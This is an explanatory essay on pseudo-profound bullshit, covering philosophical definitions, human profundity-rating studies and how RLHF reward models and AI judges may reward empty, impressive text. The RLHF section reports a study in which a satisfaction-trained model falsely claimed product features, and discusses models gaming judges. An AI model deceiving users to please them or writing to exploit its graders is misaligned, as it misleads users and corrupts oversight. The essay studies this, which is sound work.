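# Pseudo-profound bullshit and the AI models and people who judge AI output

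## Empty but impressive text, and who judges AI output

Pseudo-profound bullshit is a term from psychology for grammatical text that suggests a deep meaning but has none that anyone can make clear. *On the reception and detection of pseudo-profound bullshit* (Pennycook, Cheyne and colleagues, 2015) gives the example "Hidden meaning transforms unparalleled abstract beauty" and compares it with the same six words in another order, "Unparalleled transforms meaning beauty hidden abstract". A reader couldn't paraphrase either string, but the first seems meaningful because it has a subject, a verb and an object, and people usually assume that someone wrote a well-formed sentence to tell them something. The scrambled version lacks that structure, so readers see it as nonsense and aren't impressed by it.

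A website assembled the first sentence at random from words in the Twitter feed of Deepak Chopra, who writes popular books on healing and leadership, so nobody meant anything by it either. One of Chopra's own posts, "Attention and intention are the mechanics of manifestation", is hard to tell apart from the website's sentences.

This weakness in readers now also matters for the development of language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text to write text of their own. These models produce fluent prose on almost any subject, and developers train and rank them partly on how that prose strikes a judge, which may be a person or another language model.

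### Two meanings of the word

In *On bullshit*, first published in 1986, Frankfurt (1988) argues that a statement is bullshit when the speaker doesn't care whether it is true. A liar has to keep track of the truth to lead people away from it, but a bullshitter doesn't, and may say something true by accident. Frankfurt's example is a Fourth of July orator who goes on about the Founding Fathers and divine guidance. The orator wants the audience to think of him as a patriot, not to deceive them about American history. Frankfurt compares bullshit to a counterfeit, which may be a perfect copy but is still a fake because of how it was made. A reader therefore cannot determine whether a sentence is bullshit, in this sense, from the sentence alone.

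The philosopher G. A. Cohen had a different target, obscure academic writing. In his 2002 reply, *Deeper into Bullshit*, he defined this kind of bullshit as unclear text that nobody can make clear, because any apparent clarification is no longer a version of what the text said. This definition is about the text, so an honest person who cares a great deal about truth can still write such bullshit, or read it, believe it and pass it on.

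Cohen borrowed a test from a colleague, Arthur J. Brown, which is to add "not" to a statement and see whether it becomes more or less plausible. "Hidden meaning does not transform unparalleled abstract beauty" is as believable as "Hidden meaning transforms unparalleled abstract beauty," so anyone who agreed with the second had not grasped a claim. If the plausibility doesn't change, the text is unclear, but the test will miss some unclear texts. Cohen also exempted good poetry, because he thought an unclarifiable text can be worth having for the thoughts it suggests.

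According to Prospect's *It’s all bullshit* (2025), Frankfurt answered that Cohen had refused to define "clear" and so left his own definition incomplete. A text that looks hopeless today may turn out to be original and difficult. This objection has little force against the random sentences, since there is no author's thought behind them to discover, but it does apply to ordinary prose. For *Machine Bullshit* (2025), Liang, Hu and colleagues asked people to identify empty rhetoric and three related faults in AI answers. The raters' agreement was between 0.03 and 0.18, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

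In *Bullshit for you; transcendence for me*, Craig Dalton (2016) objected that Pennycook's group, which cites Frankfurt, had labeled the statements bullshit in advance because a computer generated them, regardless of what a reader might find in them. Pennycook, Cheyne and colleagues (2016) replied in *It's still bullshit* that whether a statement is bullshit depends on how it was produced, so these statements are still bullshit even if a reader finds them profound.

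But the participants in these studies didn't know how the statements were produced. They rated the profundity of each sentence, on what the researchers named the Bullshit Receptivity scale, and could only respond to the text. The philosopher Neil Levy concluded that the psychologists would have done better to cite Cohen, who defines bullshit by its emptiness, than Frankfurt, who defines it by indifference to truth. He seems to be right. The choice of definition also matters in practice, because a sentence assembled at random, with no regard for truth, can still mean something. One of the statements reads "Your consciousness gives rise to a jumble of neural networks". A reader can take that as a fairly plain claim that minds produce brain tissue, and adding a "not" makes it much more plausible. It is bullshit by Frankfurt's definition but arguably not by Cohen's, and someone who rates it highly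 may simply have a false belief about brains.

Language models strengthen the case for Cohen's definition. Hicks, Humphries and Slater argued in 2024 that ChatGPT's output is bullshit in Frankfurt's sense because the system is indifferent to truth, whether or not it also intends to mislead anyone about what it is doing. Wyatt (2026), in *Output first*, sets out the main difficulties with this view, several of which he takes from the philosophers Gunkel and Coghlan. A human bullshitter could have cared about the truth, but people dispute whether a language model could. Developers also tune some models for correctness, so it is doubtful that those models are totally indifferent to truth. The diagnosis also covers everything a model writes. Wyatt imagines one chatbot that invents five articles when he asks for a reading list, and another that finds real flaws in his draft paper. If the fault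 lies in the producer, both outputs are equally bullshit. Routledge (2025), in *ChatGPT is not bullshit*, likewise asks for concepts that identify particular kinds of bad output instead of one verdict on all of it.

A definition based only on the text avoids these problems. Cohen preferred one because he thought critics should attack "the product, which is visible, and not the process, which is not", and a language model's inner process is much less visible than that of the French philosophers he criticized.

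AI answers are rarely as empty as the hidden-meaning sentence, though. More often they have some content but appear to have more. Cova (2024), in *What's Wrong with Bullshit*, defines bullshit in a way that fits these cases, as an assertion that seems to make an interesting contribution to some inquiry but that a minimally competent person who looked closely would find much less interesting. His example is a restaurant menu on which sardines in oil appear as the Prince of the Seas in his Sauce of the Fruits of Provence. The description reflects what is in the dish, and a trained diner could decode it, but it is still bullshit because it makes the dish sound much more interesting than it is. The strict pseudo-profound sentence is best treated as the extreme case, useful in experiments because it has no substance to confuse matters. The everyday case is an answer with a little substance and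 many style cues, which are features such as jargon, length or a confident tone that can sway a judgment without adding anything.

### How people and models judge AI output

A developer shows a person, the human rater, a question and two answers that a model has written, and asks which is better. Thousands of these choices can steer training, but people are slow and expensive, and a model in training writes far more answers than anyone could read. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains that developers therefore train a second language model, the reward model, to stand in for the raters. It reads a question and an answer and returns a number, and its training adjusts those numbers until they predict the choices people made.

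The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from the statistics of paired comparison. Write W(Q, R) for the score that answer R gets on question Q. In the version that Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, use,

P(R₁ beats R₂) = σ( W(Q, R₁) − W(Q, R₂) )

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give each answer a 50% chance of being the rater's choice. A lead of one point gives the better-scoring answer about 73%, and a lead of two points about 88%.

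Next, the model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm alters the model so that high-scoring answers become more probable and low-scoring ones less so. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Developers commonly add a penalty that keeps the model from straying too far from where it started, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats over-optimisation of the reward as one of the standard problems of the method. This problem arises because no human reads most of these answers. The reward model scores them using whatever it picked up from the raters' choices, including any habits that had nothing to do with quality.

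Some developers train on a fixed set of human preferences, and others collect new ones during training. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes these approaches as offline and online RLHF. New preferences can help correct a reward model's errors, but only if the raters recognize the bad answers that it scored highly.

A general-purpose language model can also judge answers in place of a specially trained scorer. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reproduces a well-known prompt for this purpose from MT-Bench, a test of chat models. The judge must compare two answers to a user's question, considering their helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail. It must ignore the answers' length and order, write a short explanation, and end with a letter for the winner or for a tie. The prompt includes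 no advice on telling depth from the appearance of depth.

Other prompts require less of the judge. In *When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain* (2026), a study of how to steer a model's behavior from inside, an AI judge scored 960 answers for linguistic coherence alone, with the lowest mark for unintelligible or disconnected language. A judge following that instruction might reasonably give a pseudo-profound sentence some credit for its grammar, so it makes sense to check what a judge had to decide before calling its verdict gullible.

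Judgments of AI output affect training in several ways. Developers can train a reward model on human choices, then use its scores to train the language model. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback, an AI judge supplies the preferences instead of people, so its preferences shape training from the start. Other methods skip the reward model and train the language model directly on the preferred and rejected answers. Rankings have a less direct effect. An AI judge's choices determine each model's win rate, and developers who want a higher win rate have a reason to build models whose answers the judge will pick. A 2026 survey with the same title as the textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), also covers training on verifiable rewards, where the reward comes from a check, such as whether a calculation gives the right result. Impressive phrasing doesn't raise the reward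 in such a check, but it can when the quality of an answer is a matter of impression, as it is with advice, explanations or essays.

The raters' data already contain small tilts that a reward model could learn. In a sample of 2,500 training examples, Bharadwaj and colleagues looked at the pairs in which one answer contained jargon and the other did not, and found that people had chosen the one with jargon 54.4% of the time. For answers laid out as lists the figure was 65.5%. Neither number shows that people liked the jargon or the lists as such, since the more technical answer may also have been the better informed. But the reward model gets only the choice, without the reason for it, and jargon is easier to pick up than knowledge. (In controlled tests, the same researchers found, reward models and AI judges do favor several such cues more often than people do.)

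It is clearer how training on approval can affect a model's honesty. Liang and colleagues tried to directly measure the indifference to truth that Frankfurt described. They treated the probability a model gives to a statement in a multiple-choice question as its belief, then computed how strongly its claims correlate with those beliefs. Their Bullshit Index is one minus the absolute value of that correlation. A model scores near 1 if its claims are unrelated to its beliefs, and near 0 if it is truthful. A consistent liar also scores near 0 because its claims are the reverse of its beliefs, which fits Frankfurt's distinction between lying and bullshitting.

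They also ran a simulated shop in which an AI assistant advised customers, and compared a small open model, Llama-3-8b, before and after RLHF that rewarded immediate user satisfaction. When the assistant had no information on whether a product had the feature the customer wanted, it claimed that the feature was there in 20.9% of cases before this training and 84.5% after. When it had information that the feature was missing, it still claimed the feature was there in 11.8% of cases before and 67.9% after. This is strong evidence that rewarding satisfaction can teach a model to please, at least in a small model and a setting where pleasing and informing conflict. It isn't evidence about empty text, because a false claim such as "Yes, it supports 5G" has a clear meaning.

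### Two questions and three claims

The rest of the inquiry is about whether empty but impressive text fools AI judges as it fools people, and whether training, or a capable model, can exploit the same weakness in the people who rate the model's work.

Discussions of empty but impressive text and of who judges AI output tend to conflate three claims: that an AI judge overrates empty text, that it does so for the same reason people do, and that a model benefits as a result. Each claim needs different evidence. The second and third depend on the first, but an AI judge can overrate empty text for different reasons than people do, and without any model benefiting.

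A judge that gives empty text a high mark may give everything a high mark, so the mark alone doesn't show that the judge overrates empty text. Pennycook and colleagues allowed for this in people by separating response bias, a general tendency to give high ratings, from sensitivity, the ability to rate meaningful statements above empty ones. The distinction matters even more in RLHF, because the Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two answers' scores. If a reward model adds one point to every answer, the extra point cancels out and no comparison changes. Poor sensitivity does change comparisons. If the model adds the point only to an impressive but empty answer, the probability that this answer is preferred over an equally scored rival rises from 50% to 73%.

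The claim about reasons is much harder to establish. Pennycook and colleagues proposed two mechanisms in people. Some readers may initially accept whatever they read as true or meaningful, and need effort to undo that. Others may not notice that anything needs scrutiny, and so mistake vagueness for profundity. A language model could give the same rating for a different reason, perhaps because words like "infinite" and "transcends" tended to appear near praise in its training text. A model that gives a bad verdict also hasn't necessarily missed the problem. *Falsehood and Impossibility Are Different Directions in an AI's Representation of Language* (2026) reports that information about whether a sentence is coherent builds up inside a model before it answers, and predicts how the model will classify the sentence. The author declines to call this a concept of impossibility, and classifying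 sentences is a different task from grading their depth. Still, if a model had such information and praised the sentence anyway, inattention would be the wrong diagnosis, and a remedy that works on inattentive people might not help.

A model gains from an empty answer only if a judge ranks it above a plain, useful one and a training process or ranking acts on the result. An empty answer that gets three points out of five gains nothing if a useful answer to the same question gets four. The judge's preference doesn't have to resemble human psychology, because a model can benefit from a quirk of its reward model that no person shares. RLHF makes high-scoring answers more likely whatever the reason for the score, so a model can drift towards impressive but empty text without intending to. A capable model might also produce such text without further training, by working out who will judge the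 answer and writing for that reader. Evidence about one of these routes is of little use for understanding the other.

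## Rating studies: who finds meaningless statements profound

Much of what psychologists know about how empty text impresses people comes from studies in which volunteers read short meaningless sentences and rate how profound they are. Pennycook and colleagues published the first four of these studies together in 2015. Many researchers have since reused the sentences from those studies, and some have given them to language models.

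### The four original studies

Pennycook's group made the Bullshit Receptivity scale from ten sentences generated by two websites. One is the generator that shuffles words from Chopra's Twitter feed. The other, Seb Pearce's New Age Bullshit Generator, does the same with a list of profound-sounding words that Pearce compiled. One of the ten sentences is "Imagination is inside exponential space time events". Participants rate each sentence as 1 (not at all profound), 2 (somewhat profound), 3 (fairly profound), 4 (definitely profound) or 5 (very profound). A person's bullshit receptivity is the mean of their ten ratings.

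In Study 1, 279 undergraduates at the University of Waterloo rated the sentences for course credit. The mean rating was 2.6, with 18.3% of students averaging below 2 and 27.2% averaging above 3. The scale's reliability, measured by Cronbach's alpha, was .82. Alpha is close to 1 when people who rate one item highly tend to rate the others highly too, so the students were probably responding to something the ten sentences share rather than to particular phrases.

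The researchers concluded that the students "largely failed to detect that the statements are bullshit". That may be a little strong. Four of the five rating options were "somewhat profound" or higher, so a student who found a sentence faintly interesting had to choose one of those. The instructions also described the sentences as "taken from relevant websites" and asked the students to think about what each might mean. The researchers point out that people may assume a statement in a psychology study is there to convey something. That's a sensible assumption, and it means the ratings partly reflect trust in the experimenter.

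For Study 2, the researchers recruited 198 Americans through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, and removed eleven who admitted to sometimes answering at random. The remaining 187 rated twenty generated sentences and ten of Chopra's real posts, chosen for their vagueness. The posts were rated somewhat higher on average (2.77) than the generated sentences (2.46), but the two sets of ratings correlated at .88, so people who admired the real posts tended strongly to admire the generated sentences too.

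Studies 3 and 4 added meaningful sentences. Both used motivational quotations, such as "A wet person does not fear the rain", and Study 3 also used mundane statements, such as "Newborn babies require constant attention".

| Study | Raters | Empty sentences | Motivational quotations | Mundane statements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 279 students | 2.6 | not used | not used |
| 2 | 187 online workers | 2.46 | not used | not used |
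| 3 | 114 online workers | 2.72 (including Chopra's posts) | 3.05 | 1.44 |
| 4 | 232 online workers | 2.29 | 3.13 | not used |

On average, people rated the meaningful quotations above the empty sentences, by a third of a point in Study 3 and by more than four fifths of a point in Study 4. They also rated the empty sentences far above the plain, true sentence about babies. The question was about profundity, so this doesn't show that they preferred nonsense to information. A person can reasonably think the sentence about babies is true and useful but not at all profound.

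The smaller gap in Study 3 may have to do with the mix of sentences. The empty sentences included Chopra's posts, which people like more than the random sentences. The mundane statements may also have made everything else look deeper by comparison, and Pennycook's group left those statements out of Study 4 partly because they couldn't rule this out.

### Who gives the high ratings

The Study 1 students also took several tests, and those who did well tended to give the sentences lower ratings. Receptivity correlated at −.33 with scores on the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of short word problems whose obvious answers are wrong, and at −.37 with verbal intelligence, measured with a twelve-word vocabulary quiz. It correlated at .27 with religious belief and at .31 with ontological confusion, a tendency to take sentences like "A rock lives for a long time" as literally true.

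These are respectable correlations for psychology, but they leave a lot unexplained. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation that two measures have in common. That share is about 14% for verbal intelligence and 11% for cognitive reflection, so plenty of people with good vocabularies must have found the sentences profound.

Later studies support the general pattern. *Do people with higher IQ rate pseudo-profound made-up statements as less profound* (Erceg, Greenberg and Cobeta, 2024) found a correlation of −.28 between IQ and profundity ratings among 672 people, using new sentences such as "Innocence itself interacts with unique acceptance". *People with lower cognitive ability more likely to fall for pseudo-profound bullshit* (Dolan, 2025) reports that a 2025 meta-analysis, which pooled the results of many studies, also found that people more receptive to such statements tended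 to have lower cognitive ability and greater faith in intuition.

Wood, Jawadi and Hengerer (2024), in *Abstract Thought Leads to Unparalleled Beauty*, tested 213 adults aged 24 to 78. They found that older adults did better on the scale than younger and middle-aged adults, partly because they knew more words. Vocabulary may help because someone who knows precisely what "imparts" and "subtle" mean can more easily notice that good health can't impart reality to subtle creativity.

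But these studies didn't change readers' vocabulary or habits of reflection to see whether their ratings would change. People who enjoy puzzles might differ from other people in schooling, taste or how seriously they take a survey. Carelessness alone probably doesn't explain the results, which were similar without the roughly 35% of Study 1 students who failed a check on whether they had read the instructions. The order of the tasks doesn't seem to explain them either. Study 1 students did the reasoning problems first, which could have put them in a critical mood, while Study 2 participants rated the sentences first, and the correlations were similar.

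### Generous raters and raters who can't tell

The two mechanisms that Pennycook's group proposed, response bias and a failure to detect that anything is wrong, come from separate lines of research.

The idea of response bias draws on the psychologist Daniel Gilbert, who argued, following Spinoza, that people must first believe a statement in order to understand it, and that rejecting it takes further work. In a 1993 experiment Gilbert and two colleagues depleted people's mental resources and found that they came to believe information labeled as false. It's a leap from there to pseudo-profound sentences, as Pennycook's group acknowledges, since Gilbert's statements at least had a meaning to believe. ("The heart produces all mental activity" is false but perfectly clear.)

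The idea of failed detection comes from research on reasoning. An argument can be logically valid and have a conclusion that is hard to believe, and someone who doesn't register the clash has no reason to stop and think. Likewise, a reader who doesn't register that "Wholeness quiets infinite phenomena" lacks a clear claim may take its vagueness for depth. (The anthropologist Dan Sperber's "guru effect" is a close relative.)

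A mean rating of empty sentences can't distinguish between these mechanisms. Signal detection theory can, at least in principle. Researchers developed it for tasks such as spotting a faint stimulus, where an observer may say "yes" often because of good eyesight or because of a habit of saying "yes". *Pre-stimulus beta power mediates explicit and implicit perceptual biases*, a study of perception, gives the standard formulas for sensitivity, d′, and for the criterion, c, which measures response bias:

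d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [ z(H) + z(F) ]

For profundity judgments, H is the hit rate, the share of meaningful statements that a reader calls profound, and F is the false alarm rate, the share of meaningless statements they call profound. The function z converts a proportion to a position on the standard bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 60% becomes about 0.25 and 95% becomes about 1.64. A d′ of zero means that the reader can't tell the two kinds of statement apart. The reader leans towards answering "profound" if c is negative and against it if c is positive.

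Suppose Ruth and Tom each rate twenty empty sentences and twenty good aphorisms, and a rating of 3 or more counts as calling a sentence profound. Each gives twelve of the empty sentences a 3 and the other eight a 2, so each has a mean rating of 2.6 for the empty sentences, the same as the Waterloo students', and a false alarm rate of 60%. But Ruth gives 3 or more to nineteen of the aphorisms, and Tom to only twelve.

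| | Mean rating of empty sentences | F | H | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 2.6 | 60% | 95% | 1.39 | −0.95 |
| Tom | 2.6 | 60% | 60% | 0 | −0.25 |

Ruth can tell aphorisms from empty sentences quite well, but she is very quick to call a sentence profound. Tom is only a little generous, but he can't tell the two apart at all. If Ruth became strict enough to bring her c to zero, she would call about 76% of the aphorisms profound and only 24% of the empty sentences. If Tom did the same, he would call half of each profound. Advice to be more skeptical would help Ruth a good deal, but it would just make Tom reject aphorisms along with empty sentences.

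The calculation uses an arbitrary cutoff of 3. Also, a reader who never calls an empty sentence profound has a false alarm rate of zero, which makes z infinite. Researchers have to adjust such scores before using them.

Pennycook's group used a simpler measure called bullshit sensitivity, which is each person's mean rating of the quotations minus their mean rating of the empty sentences. *Bullshit-sensitivity predicts prosocial behavior* (2018) warns that difference scores have inherent scaling problems. For example, a cautious person who never rates anything above 3 can't show as large a gap as someone who uses the whole scale. *Cognitive load and individual differences as drivers of health-related misinformation* (2026) uses the same term for the tendency to find empty sentences profound, which is nearly the opposite of what Pennycook's group meant.

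The evidence for response bias is fairly good. In Study 3, the 22 people who gave unusually high ratings to the mundane statements also rated the empty sentences higher than everyone else did and scored lower on the reasoning problems. People who rated the empty sentences higher also tended to rate the real quotations higher, with correlations of .38 in Study 3 and .43 in Study 4.

The evidence for failed detection is weaker. In Study 3, people who reasoned better had higher sensitivity scores, with a correlation of .23. In Study 4 the correlation was .10, too small to distinguish from zero in that sample, although it rose to .19 among people who didn't know who Chopra was. *Who Falls for Misinformation and Why?* mentions recent signal detection work that connects receptivity with a lower threshold for accepting information as true, rather than a poorer ability to tell true from false. Judging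 truth is a different task from judging profundity, but this work also gives less support to failed detection.

The results also depend heavily on which meaningful sentences the researchers choose. The quotations in these studies use plain words about rivers and rain, while the empty sentences are full of "consciousness" and "the infinite". Someone who enjoys New Age vocabulary and finds proverbs trite would get a low sensitivity score without being any worse at spotting emptiness. Pennycook's group accepts that the two sets need a closer match. Researchers also disagree about which sentences are supposed to be deep. *Misperceiving Bullshit as Profound Is Associated with Favorable Views*, a 2016 study of political attitudes, gives "A wet person does not fear the rain" as an example of a mundane statement, which it is if taken literally.

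### Whether readers found real meaning

Calling these ratings false alarms assumes that the sentences had no meaning to find, which Dalton didn't accept. He read "Wholeness quiets infinite phenomena" to a friend who had studied Tibetan Buddhism for more than ten years, and she answered, "Wow – that's interesting, who said that?" She kept thinking about it after he told her that a computer had. Dalton interpreted the sentence in Buddhist terms, in which phenomena are the passing thoughts and emotions that distract the mind, and contemplating wholeness can quiet them.

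He compares the sentences to Zen koans, such as the question about the sound of one hand clapping, which teachers value for interrupting ordinary thinking rather than for stating anything. In his view, a reader needs minutes or even months with such a sentence, and researchers should study what happens in the reader's mind. He admits that he can't interpret "Hidden meaning transforms unparalleled abstract beauty" literally, but says that he can't do so with the poet Kahlil Gibran's "Beauty is eternity gazing at itself in a mirror" either. He suggests that people who found the sentences profound may have been more "Eastern" in their thinking, and that a test that labels them ontologically confused isn't culturally neutral.

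In their reply, Pennycook and colleagues defended the label and tested a prediction they drew from Dalton's argument. If high ratings came from skilled interpretation, reflective and verbally able people should give higher ratings, especially to the sentences that are easiest to interpret. To test this, they compared the five generated sentences with the highest ratings in Study 2 and the five with the lowest. Ability on the reasoning problems correlated at −.36 with ratings of the top five and at −.23 with ratings of the bottom five. Better reasoners therefore tended to give lower ratings to both sets, and if anything this tendency was stronger for the sentences rated most profound overall.

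This is a good answer to the idea that the admirers were simply better interpreters, but other measures in the same comparison went the other way, which weakens it. Ontological confusion, for instance, was more strongly linked to ratings of the bottom five (.47) than of the top five (.38). Some admirers may also have had an interpretation in mind, since the participants only gave numbers. The researchers suggest that reflective people may well construct a meaning and then realize that it is their own and not the author's, which is plausible, but they didn't test it.

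A direct test would be to ask everyone who rated a sentence 4 or 5 to explain it in plain words. If their explanations agreed, the sentence would be conveying something, however it was produced. If each reader gave a different meaning, Dalton could still say that they had benefited from the exercise, but the benefit would have come from the readers, not the sentence. This seems the right way to distinguish his claim from the psychologists', and on Cohen's definition it would also settle whether the sentences deserve their label.

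The friend also wanted to know who had said it. A respected name is a reason to expect that a hard sentence is worth the effort. Pennycook's group cites earlier research in which readers thought better of poems attributed to prestigious authors. *The psychology of pseudo-profound bullshit* (Dolan, 2024) describes a later study in which people found nonsense more credible when it came from a scientist than from a spiritual guru. Relying on a name isn't necessarily foolish, but it does let meaningless statements from famous sources go unchallenged.

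### Scientific and corporate language

The original sentences all belong to one genre, which many readers dislike. In *Individual differences in receptivity to scientific bullshit*, Evans, Sleegers and Mlakar (2020) tested whether the same people are receptive to scientific-sounding nonsense. They replaced the main words in real physical laws with random entries from a physics glossary, producing claims about things like "the total magnetic sublimation through a stiff photon". In three studies, 1,948 Americans rated ten of these sentences for truthfulness, from 1 to 5, and also rated the original sentences for profundity.

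Ratings of profound and scientific nonsense correlated at .60, although the researchers had expected them to be unrelated or even opposed. A taste for mysticism therefore can't fully explain the ratings, since scientific nonsense has no obvious appeal to a mystic. A habit of agreeing can't fully explain them either. Evans's group measured that habit with a personality questionnaire whose items come in opposing pairs, so anyone who agrees with both items in a pair is agreeing regardless of content. The habit correlated only weakly with either kind of receptivity (.18 for profound nonsense and .16 for scientific), and controlling for it didn't change the main results.

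In two of the three studies, participants also rated real physical laws. They gave the real laws a mean of 3.01 and the fake ones 2.75, so they could only just tell them apart. The fake laws differ from the statements in the earlier studies because a physicist would reject the photon sentence at once, while no expertise will reveal what "Wholeness quiets infinite phenomena" asserts. Most participants lacked the knowledge to check either the real laws or the fakes, so they had to go by how the sentences sounded. Basic scientific knowledge didn't help much, since scores on a short true-or-false quiz, with items such as "The center of the Earth is very hot", did not reliably predict lower ratings of the fake laws. Belief in the value of science went with slightly higher ratings of both the fake laws (.12) and the real ones (.15).

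Shane Littrell, a researcher at Cornell University, has run similar studies of office language. *New study finds link between receptivity to “corporate bullshit” and weaker leadership* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2026) describes four studies in which 1,018 working adults in the United States and Canada rated statements for "business savvy" on a five-point scale. Some statements were real quotations from business leaders, and an algorithm built the others from buzzwords. Littrell's target, in the definition that Fortune (2026) quotes, is "dubious information that is misleadingly impressive, important, informative, or otherwise engaging". He doesn't object to all jargon, since technical terms can be useful to people who share them.

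People who rated the generated statements highly did worse on tests of analytic thinking. They were also more likely to find company mission statements inspiring and to see their own supervisors as charismatic. They made worse choices when Littrell described workplace situations and asked them to choose what to do. Their receptivity to corporate bullshit predicted this better than any other measure. Buzzwords may damage judgment, or people who already have poor judgment may be easier to impress. The results fit both explanations equally well. Littrell cautions against using the scale to screen job applicants.

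The comparison itself also has a problem. According to Chuniversiteit's *Corporate bullshit considered harmful*, the first study used ten generated statements and ten real quotations from leaders of Fortune 500 companies, and people could hardly tell whether six of the statements were real or generated. Littrell excluded those six and then found a clear difference between the two sets. The exclusion may improve the scale, but it also makes executives' language look easier to tell from nonsense than it was in the full set. Some of the real quotations may also be meaningless.

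Littrell takes his work to show that receptivity depends heavily on context. In his example, a business professional laughs at "vibrational energies" and then goes to work and falls for a "customer differentiated value proposition". Such people surely exist, but his corporate scale also correlates positively with other measures of bullshit receptivity, as Evans's scale did. There is probably a general tendency, modified by familiarity and taste. The correlation of .60 between the scientific and profound versions is consistent with this, since it means they share about 36% of their variance.

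### Confidence in one's own judgment

People are not very good at judging how well they can spot empty sentences. Dolan (2025), in *Overconfidence in bullshit detection linked to cognitive blind spots and narcissistic traits*, describes two Slovak studies by Vladimíra Čavojová, Jakub Šrol and Ivan Brezina, with 596 and 433 participants. Participants sorted empty sentences and real motivational sayings into "profound" and "not profound", then estimated their own score and guessed how others had done. The lowest scorers overestimated their performance and thought they had done better than others, while the highest scorers underestimated their performance.

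Some of this pattern would appear even if nobody had any insight into their own performance. If everyone guessed that they did about average, those below average would guess too high and those above it too low. So the studies don't establish that poor detectors are especially blind to their own ability. They do show that confidence is a poor guide to skill here. Participants with higher self-esteem, for example, gave themselves higher estimates but were no more accurate. This matters to anyone who selects judges by asking them how good they are.

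The same researchers asked participants how often they bullshit other people. Those who said they often do it to persuade or impress tended to be worse at recognizing empty sentences. But people who scored high on Machiavellianism, a trait that involves manipulating others, reported more bullshitting and were also better at recognizing empty sentences.

### Low stakes and single sentences

Participants lose nothing by calling an empty sentence profound. The students at Waterloo got their course credit whatever they answered, and Evans's participants earned about 15 cents a minute. *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* explains that, in signal detection theory, an observer's criterion can shift with the payoffs for hits and false alarms, so the lack of stakes may affect the ratings. If each false alarm cost a dollar, Ruth would presumably become stricter and do much better,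 while Tom could save money only by calling fewer sentences of either sort profound. Without stakes, it's hard to know how many of the people who averaged above 3 would have acted on what they read or paid for more of it. Littrell's workplace problems are closer to real decisions, but participants chose between responses to a described situation and didn't have to carry out a plan written in buzzwords.

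Participants also see each sentence without any surrounding text. Someone who comes across "Good health imparts reality to subtle creativity" in a book can read on to see whether the author explains it, and may lose patience if no explanation comes. But a few sensible pages might also lead the reader to give an empty sentence more credit than it would get by itself. A person who rates AI output usually has a user's question to compare the answer with, and often a second answer as well. "Wholeness quiets infinite phenomena" would look much worse as a reply to someone who had asked how to lower their blood pressure.

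## Experiments on how ease, difficulty and technical ornament sway readers

The rating studies compare people with one another, so they can't show which features of a text make it impressive. Experimenters can find out by comparing how people judge two versions of a text that differ in one respect. Some have made a text easier or harder to read, and others have added technical material that contributes nothing. The results seem to conflict. People are more inclined to believe a statement that is easy to read, and they think less of an author who uses needlessly long words. But they prefer explanations that mention irrelevant brain science, and they rate research more highly when its abstract includes a meaningless equation.

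### Ease and belief

Processing fluency is how easy a text feels to read or take in. It depends partly on content, but also on things that have nothing to do with content. Schwarz, Jalbert and colleagues (2020), in *Metacognitive experiences as information*, list several that researchers have manipulated, including the contrast between letters and background, the font, the legibility of handwriting, the clarity of a recording and the familiarity of a speaker's accent. (The nearest counterpart in a language model is probably how predictable it finds the text.)

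Reber and Schwarz (1999), in *Effects of perceptual fluency on judgments of truth*, tested whether legibility affects belief. They showed 229 undergraduates 32 statements such as "Osorno is in Chile", half about well-known cities and half about obscure ones. Some statements appeared in blue or red, which are easy to read on a white screen, and others in green, yellow or light blue, which are harder to read. The students judged the harder-to-read statements true about as often as chance would predict, and the easier ones more often than that. Legibility therefore swayed judgments it had no bearing on, but the effect was very small, at about 0.13 standard deviations.

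Ease is sometimes a useful guide, because a coherent argument is easier to follow than an incoherent one. But according to *Repetition increases belief in climate-skeptical claims, even for climate science endorsers*, people are more sensitive to their feelings than to the source of those feelings. A reader who finds a statement easy usually doesn't ask whether that is because of its logic or its lettering.

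Repetition also makes a statement easier to process, and psychologists have studied it far more than legibility. In the usual experiment, people read a list of statements whose truth they are unlikely to know, then rate the truth of a second list that mixes the old statements with new ones. Unkelbach, Bayer and colleagues (2011) give an example from a 1977 study, the claim that when a man in Malaya goes to jail for drunkenness, his wife goes too. People who hear this claim a second time believe it more. Psychologists call this the illusory truth effect.

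Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, pooled 182 studies with 31,184 participants and estimated that repeating a statement raises its truth rating by 0.37 standard deviations. If ratings follow a bell curve, a repeated statement would be rated higher than a new one about 60% of the time, where 50% would mean no effect. The estimate is corrected for unpublished small studies with weak results, which is necessary because 96% of the studies in an earlier review had reported statistically significant results. The effect also varies greatly between studies. But a 2010 meta-analysis of older work estimated it at 0.39 to 0.50, so closer scrutiny has lowered the estimate only a little.

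Bowes and Fazio (2026), in *Does repetition increase perceived truth equally for conspiracy and trivia statements?*, cite experiments in which repetition made statements seem truer even when they contradicted people's prior knowledge, and also after delays of up to a month. Ye's group reports that the effect persists when researchers reward people for accuracy. Differences in cognitive ability seem to have little influence on it. Bullshit receptivity differs in this respect, because people who reasoned well rated empty sentences lower.

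The illusory-truth effect depends on how people process a statement and on the information around it. Bell, Nadarevic and colleagues, in *The illusory-truth effect and its absence under accuracy-focused processing are robust*, found no effect when people focused on whether the statements were accurate. Navarrete, Lorenzoni and Vespignani (2026), in *Warning and contextual mechanisms in the illusory truth effect*, found that warnings weakened it. *The Not So Illusory Truth Effect* reports an online experiment with 4,947 people in which the effect was much smaller when most of the information was false. Most participants in that condition showed no effect, and some believed a statement less when they saw it again. Silva, Garcia-Marques and Mello (2016) taught people to associate ease with falsehood, although this was harder when the ease came from repetition than from color contrast. These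 results suggest that people treat familiarity as evidence, which is sensible when most of what they hear is true.

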